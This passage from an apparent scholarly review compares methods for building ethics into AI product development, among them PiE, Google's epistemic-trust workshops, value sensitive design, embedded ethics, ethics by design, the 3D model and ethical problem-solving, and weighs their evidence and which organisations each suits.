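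*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It covers more than 70 workshops with Google engineering teams between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. A typical workshop lasted one or two days. The team considered a story about its own technology in the future and played the roles of users, regulators or people who might misuse it. It then discussed the values at stake and wrote down what it would do. The facilitators asked questions and left the answers to the engineers, so the workshops relied less on expert analysis than PiE does, but they shared its aim of working with teams instead of policing them.

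Lange and colleagues wanted to know why some teams engaged and others didn't. Their answer is "epistemic trust", the degree to which people find a workshop, its facilitators and its content credible and worth taking seriously. They divide it into five dimensions and list 24 ways to lose it, including these:

| Dimension | Example of failure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the content bears on the team's work | The story doesn't fit the project | "This doesn't apply to us" | Tailor the story to the product |
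| Inclusivity: everyone can speak and disagree | Senior staff dominate | Junior staff stay silent | Collect written answers before the discussion |
| Agency: the team sees ethics as its own responsibility | Participants pass the question to someone else | "That's a policy decision" | Return to what the team controls |
| Authority: the facilitators are credible | A facilitator gets the technology wrong | Exchanged glances and withdrawal | Admit the error and let a more technical colleague step in |
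| Alignment: ethics supports the team's goals | Participants see ethics as a constraint | Talk of "ethics police" | Present ethics as a way to do the job well |

The responses in the table illustrate five of their nine design principles. The other four are to challenge assumptions without seeming to attack people, to agree on goals beforehand, to explain why role-play is useful, and to write the results into the team's ordinary planning documents. The last seems especially important, because teams showed signs of continued attention to commitments recorded in those documents, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually left little evidence of follow-up.

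Canca's account of the "ethics police" failure has some support. Participants who saw ethics as a constraint had often just been through compulsory ethics training or a review, and had found it disappointing or impossible to apply. In one workshop, an engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the facilitators had come to impose constraints. The mood improved after the facilitators explained that the team would be examining its own choices. Policing may well make later cooperation harder, but badly run training seems to do the same.

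The agency failure is a harder problem for PiE, because the model does treat some questions as policy decisions. A developer of the health coach is right to say that whether to sell it to insurers isn't her decision. But her team still decides how much data the coach stores, so she would be avoiding her own responsibility if she stopped there. First responders need to learn to pass a question on and still deal with the part that remains theirs.

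Four of the failures come from conflicting demands. For example, a facilitator who knows the technology well may start to accept the engineers' view of the problem, and one who justifies ethics as good for the product may lose the ability to question the product itself. Both risks are probably greater in the PiE model, because the ethicist spends longer with the team and Canca relies heavily on the argument that ethics produces better technology.

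All this advice is useful, but the evidence that it works is weak. The teams volunteered, so the engineers most hostile to ethics probably did not take part. Lange and colleagues did not formally measure outcomes or test whether their principles prevent the failures, and they followed up with teams only where they could. All seven authors work or have worked at Google, and three own stock in its parent company. They call their findings hypotheses and accept that no workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values.

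### When a method is compulsory

In an earlier study, *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) tested RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for making ethical decisions, with teams that were required to use it. Five teams of four or five bachelor's students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland had ten weeks to design and prototype a futuristic product. The researchers interviewed each team afterwards.

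The teams disliked the method, and none wanted to continue using it. They found that it didn't fit their design process, and one team remembered it only after designing something. Another complained that it "didn't give us any answers to anything". The teams did their real ethical thinking in ordinary group discussions and then fitted the results into the required steps.

Requiring the method still had some effect. The teams recorded their decisions and reasons, and began to talk about their own responsibility. One team decided to tie its product to the owner's biometric data so that nobody else could misuse it. But the study had no comparison group, so another method, or just an instruction to discuss ethics, might have worked as well. The participants were also students working on imaginary products, with less to lose than a company team.

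The result is mildly encouraging for PiE. A team that works with an ethicist gets the discussion the students found useful, as well as help with the answers. But the Lab requires teams to rate the product with the Box, and a team could easily fill in the ratings after making its decisions, as the students did. The Lab could reduce that risk by having the ethicist and the team rate the product together before the design is final.

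### From discussion to product

Even a team that takes ethics seriously may not change its product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. This was a time of layoffs, and several participants lost their jobs before or after taking part.

These specialists had become fairly good at getting companies to adopt their methods. They built personal relationships with product teams and started with widely used products or easy fixes. A tool that worked for one team could then become part of the company's shared software. Some specialists added a fairness measure to the system engineers already used to compare versions of a product. Others introduced an ethics review before release, which was optional at first and later, with the leadership's support, required alongside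 the privacy and security reviews.

They had much less success in changing products. Measuring a problem rarely upset anyone, but fixing it could delay a launch or remove a feature, and the product team usually made the final decision. One applied scientist recalled being told that a product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found. That company had clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release process, so a good playbook and process were not enough. On another product, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs that people could misuse. The product team kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

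Three arguments for a change tended to work: that a law required it or soon would, that it would improve the product, and that the company was facing a public crisis. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because problems that fit none of these arguments rarely get attention. One product manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

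Canca's advice to involve ethicists early would help with some of this. One participant said that product teams mostly thought about responsible AI at the end, when collecting better data was no longer realistic. A Strategy that sets priorities in advance could help too, if leadership enforces it. But her argument that ethics improves products is strongest when a problem affects many customers. Suppose the health coach gives poor advice to people with a rare disease, who make up 0.1% of its users. Fixing that would hardly change the company's results, so the ethicist would need a policy that protects small groups even when doing so isn't profitable.

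## How PiE differs from other ways of building ethics into design

PiE is one of several methods for addressing ethics while a product is being developed. Five others make useful comparisons: value sensitive design, embedded ethics, the European Commission's ethics by design, ethical problem-solving and the 3D model. They differ mainly in who does the ethical thinking. It may be an ethicist, the developers or an outside board, with or without the people the product affects.

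### Asking the people affected

The health coach's users with a rare disease would have had a better chance if someone had asked them what they needed before the team built it. Value sensitive design makes such questions part of the method. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide the work into three kinds of investigation, which a team combines and repeats as the design develops:

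- Conceptual investigations identify whom the technology affects and which values are at stake, and define those values carefully.
- Empirical investigations study the people themselves, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation.
- Technical investigations examine how the technology's features help or hinder those values, and develop better ones.

Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. Designers often forget the indirect ones. Friedman and colleagues give the example of medical records systems, which designers built for hospitals, insurers and doctors with too little regard for patients' privacy.

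In one of their case studies, researchers put a large screen in an office and showed a live view of the plaza outside, hoping it would do workers as much good as a window. Their conceptual work led them to consider the people crossing the plaza, who didn't know they were on the screen. The team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether one person or millions would see the images. An ethicist could have worked out by reasoning alone that the passers-by had an interest in privacy, but not that women and men would see it differently.

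PiE has an equivalent of the conceptual investigation but not of the empirical one. AI Ethics Lab wants organisations to ask whom their technology affects, how, and whose lives it could improve. But the collaborators it names are experts in ethics, technology and the field of application. Its optional sessions on user experience come closest to consulting the people affected, but applicants rejected by a hiring system aren't its users. The published procedure has no step for interviewing them, though a PiE team could still do so.

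Canca could reply that people's wishes don't settle what is right, and Friedman and colleagues would agree. In their work on UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, the designers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, but left users to weigh other values, such as walkable neighbourhoods or space for businesses. Someone has to argue for a choice like that, and PiE's ethicists are well placed to do so. Value sensitive design also gives limited help with whom to consult. In theory almost anyone could be an indirect stakeholder, and *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that researchers decide for themselves whom to prioritise.

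Some versions of value-sensitive design give stakeholders power over a feature. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) describes "value dams", meaning that designers drop an option if a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to it. If 5% of job applicants strongly objected to software that read their social media, the team might remove that feature even if the other 95% didn't mind. In PiE, by contrast, the company chooses among the options that the analysis permits.

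### An ethicist on the team

In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) use the term to mean ethicists and developers of medical AI working together from planning to implementation. This is much closer to PiE than another use of the term, teaching ethics within engineering courses. Ideally the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team, but if there isn't enough money for that, an ethicist from elsewhere should regularly join its meetings. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, who spent years with biological engineers at Harvard's Wyss Institute, attending lab meetings, co-writing papers and helping draft research protocols.

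McLennan and colleagues don't prescribe an ethical theory, but they require the ethicist to say which one she is using and why it suits the project. They also say the team should agree at the start on who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements. The lead developer may well keep the final say.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have used embedded ethics since 2019 in seven health projects, including diagnostic tools for skin diseases and robots to assist older people. In *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) recommend nine methods based on these projects. Several come from social science, such as observing developers at work and holding interviews or focus groups with developers and the people affected. Embedded ethics therefore has the empirical step that PiE lacks.

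Daniel Tigard, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the other approach, now works in Canca's team at Northeastern. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you". This is very close to Canca's contrast between policing and integration, though he mentions neither her nor PiE.

Three differences remain, apart from the social science. The most important is when an ethicist gets involved. Canca wants ethicists involved throughout, but under the Lab's procedure for analysing products, a team can do much of the analysis by itself and bring one in when core principles conflict. McLennan and colleagues think it isn't enough to call an ethicist when developers notice a problem, because developers may overlook some problems. They are probably right, since a team could easily miss a dispute over what fairness means.

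PiE also starts from three fixed core principles, whereas an embedded ethicist can choose her framework, and it covers the whole organisation. McLennan and colleagues deliberately don't try to govern development, because they think developers will talk openly only if the ethicist isn't there to control them. This may well help inside the team, but it gives the ethicist no obvious way to change a bad company policy. PiE's Strategy component at least brings such policies up for consideration.

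A fourth difference, over whether to tie ethics to business benefits, has nearly disappeared. In 2022, McLennan and colleagues wanted to keep ethics separate from efforts to make products more marketable, because mixing them invites "ethics washing", or ethics for show. They expected, though, that companies might pay for ethicists after seeing the financial benefit. By 2025, Tigard was calling embedded ethics a competitive business advantage, much as Canca describes PiE.

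Tigard also criticises companies that pay for outside expertise, receive recommendations and move on. He prefers partnerships that often last months. PiE would come close to what he criticises if a client bought only the compulsory evaluation with the Box, and close to embedded ethics if the client added joint sessions and mentoring.

### Tasks and questions for developers

Ethics by design relies much less on ethicists than PiE does. Dainow and Brey (2021) wrote their version, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, for the European Commission, though it isn't official EU guidance and applicants for EU research money don't have to follow it. They start from six principles: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. They turn these into requirements for the system, and then into tasks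 for six phases of development, from setting objectives to testing. Developers do most of the work. An ethicist helps assess the objectives and risks "if available", and the team should consult outside stakeholders about the objectives and requirements.

Dainow and Brey treat privacy and transparency as principles in their own right, whereas Canca treats them as means. This difference matters less in practice than it might seem, because both approaches require more transparency for some uses than for others. Dainow and Brey think a system that approves personal loans must explain each decision, but they accept less transparency from one that manages appointments. Canca reasons the same way about bail decisions and car software.

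They are much clearer than the Lab about stopping a project. A project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles "should not proceed". They also want every organisation to give named people the authority to enforce ethical decisions. In a small firm, a senior developer could do this part-time, and though not very independent, would at least have the power to say no. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) adopts the same definition of ethics by design, which suggests influence but doesn't show that the method works.

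The 3D model is simpler. Two philosophers at Northeastern University London proposed it in 2025, with two questions for each of three phases:

- Design: what are we building, and should we build it at all?
- Development: how should we build it, and why in that way?
- Deployment: where can we use it ethically, and whom will it affect?

The developers can answer without training in ethical theory, although they may have to investigate first. The model's creators apply it to Recall, a Windows feature that took screenshots every few seconds and stored them unencrypted. A team using the model might have written at the design stage that it should build Recall only with robust security. Managers who ignored that note couldn't later have claimed that nobody saw the problem, though the note wouldn't have given anyone the power to stop the release.

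The 3D model is more an addition to PiE than a rival. Its creators prefer Canca's three core principles to other lists, and they expect senior managers to settle the company's ethical positions the way she describes. One weakness is that the model places the question of whether the team has consulted the people affected in the deployment stage, when changes are expensive. Teams are supposed to consider it earlier, but a busy team may not.

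### A board that advises

Ethical problem-solving sounds like puzzle-solving, but it keeps the outside board that Canca wanted to move away from. Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving*, designed it as a service for companies, with a first version for Brazil:

1. A short questionnaire determines which impact surveys the company needs to complete.
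2. The surveys cover data protection, children, discrimination and consumer rights. They use existing Brazilian law to score the product, and each answer can raise or lower its impact on a principle.
3. Another survey, partly with open questions, covers what the scores miss, such as how the developers considered users' needs.
4. An ethics board outside the project reads the results and rates the product's impact as low, intermediate or high on each of six principles.
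5. The company receives recommendations that explain why each principle matters, what the company should do and how to do it, with worked examples of code.

The six principles are fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, truthfulness and sustainability. They come from a review of 200 guidelines, which found 17 common principles. Each of the six has three levels, which makes 18 sets of recommendations.

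This board addresses part of Canca's criticism because it helps companies improve products instead of just looking for things to block. But it still works separately from the engineers and learns about the product mainly through their answers. Corrêa and colleagues want that separation because they don't trust companies to evaluate themselves. They also concede that without a good board the service could become "Ethics Washing as a Service".

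### The six approaches compared

| Approach | Who does the ethical reasoning | When | Where the values come from | Part played by affected people | Who can stop the project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiE | Ethicists and the project team | Every stage | Three core principles from bioethics | The team considers them, but has no set step for consulting them | The company | The Lab's own accounts; similar workshops at Google without formal outcome measures |
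| Value sensitive design | Designers and researchers | Early and throughout | Stakeholders' values, and moral values the designers defend | Interviews, surveys and other studies | No set person, though strong objections can remove a feature | Case studies by its creators |
| Embedded ethics | An ethicist with the developers | Planning to implementation | A theory that the ethicist states and justifies | Interviews and focus groups in some projects | Whoever the team agrees on, perhaps the lead developer | Experience from seven health projects |
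| Ethics by design | Developers, with an ethicist if available | Six phases, starting with objectives | Six principles based on fundamental rights | Consultation on objectives and requirements | People with authority to enforce ethical decisions | Expert review and earlier EU-funded projects |
| Ethical problem-solving | An outside board, using the developers' answers | During development or before release | Six principles from a review of guidelines, and Brazilian law | The developers report on users' needs | The company; the board recommends | A demonstration and a hypothetical case |
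| 3D model | Developers | Design, development and deployment | Open questions about benefits, harms and who bears them | The team asks whether it has consulted them or could | The team or company, at recorded decision points | None yet |

None of this evidence shows that one approach produces better products than another. The case studies and the Munich projects show that people can use value sensitive design and embedded ethics in real projects, but the people who reported on this work also ran it.

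The best evidence for putting an outsider among developers comes from a related method, Socio-Technical Integration Research, in which a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory and questions researchers about their decisions. Lange and colleagues cite studies in several kinds of laboratory that recorded changes in what the researchers considered and did. These findings make it more plausible that an ethicist can influence a team under PiE or embedded ethics, but they are much weaker evidence on whether her influence would survive a conflict with the company's interests.

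### The same hiring algorithm, six ways

The list below gives the first step each approach would take with the hiring software from the Lab's manual. The steps other than PiE's are illustrations based on each approach's instructions, not examples from its creators.

- **PiE:** The team rates the software with the Box, as in the manual.
- **Value sensitive design:** The team lists HR staff and applicants as stakeholders, then interviews some of each, including people with gaps in their careers. It might learn that many would like a chance to explain the gap.
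- **Embedded ethics:** The ethicist attends the meeting where the team chooses its training data and asks why it wants to copy the firm's past decisions.
- **Ethics by design:** The team examines the objective and sees a problem with the score threshold. No human reads the CVs that fall below it, but Dainow and Brey rule out leaving decisions about people's professional lives to AI without human oversight and a means of redress.
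- **Ethical problem-solving:** The company fills in the surveys on discrimination and data protection and sends them to the board.
- **3D model:** The developers write down whether they should build the software at all, and on what conditions.

Most of these would probably uncover the bias against women eventually, but what a team looks at first affects what it can still change easily. Under ethics by design, a team might give up automatic rejection before collecting any data. With the Box, lack of human control is one of several low ratings, and the team could decide to make up for it with an appeals process. The interviews are the most likely to reveal something that neither the engineers nor an ethicist had thought of.

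### Which approach suits which organisation

A start-up without an ethicist should probably begin with the 3D model, because it costs little and anyone can use it. In *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 AI practitioners, 15 of them at start-ups. Seventeen named additional costs as a disadvantage of designing products ethically, and fewer than two-thirds felt they had enough time to think through the ethical implications. The start-up should also talk to a few of the people its product will affect, and decide in advance who may stop a release. It can hire an ethicist if a hard conflict comes up.

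For a hospital that develops its own AI, embedded ethics is the better choice. Patients may be too ill to protect their own interests, and an ethicist who knows the clinic can talk to them and to the staff as the design changes. This needs steady funding, but research centres have managed it. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* mentions a neurotechnology centre that had its own ethics team for ten years. A hospital that buys finished software is too late to put an ethicist in the supplier's team, so it would get more from PiE's training for the people who use AI and from a clear policy on when doctors may overrule the system.

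Publicly funded projects have good reason to use ethics by design, especially in Europe. Dainow and Brey wrote it for research proposals, and its tasks leave records that a funder can check. If the project will affect a whole city or region, the team should add the surveys and interviews of value sensitive design, since the taxpayers funding the technology may disagree about what it should do.

PiE best suits a large company with many AI products. The other approaches mostly deal with one project at a time, while PiE also trains staff and uses earlier decisions as precedents. Such a company also has the resources to fill PiE's gaps by interviewing the people affected and giving someone outside the product team the authority to stop a release.

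Ethical problem-solving would suit a regulator comparing products from many companies, because every company would answer the same questions. Corrêa and colleagues accept that companies may not adopt it unless the law requires them to.
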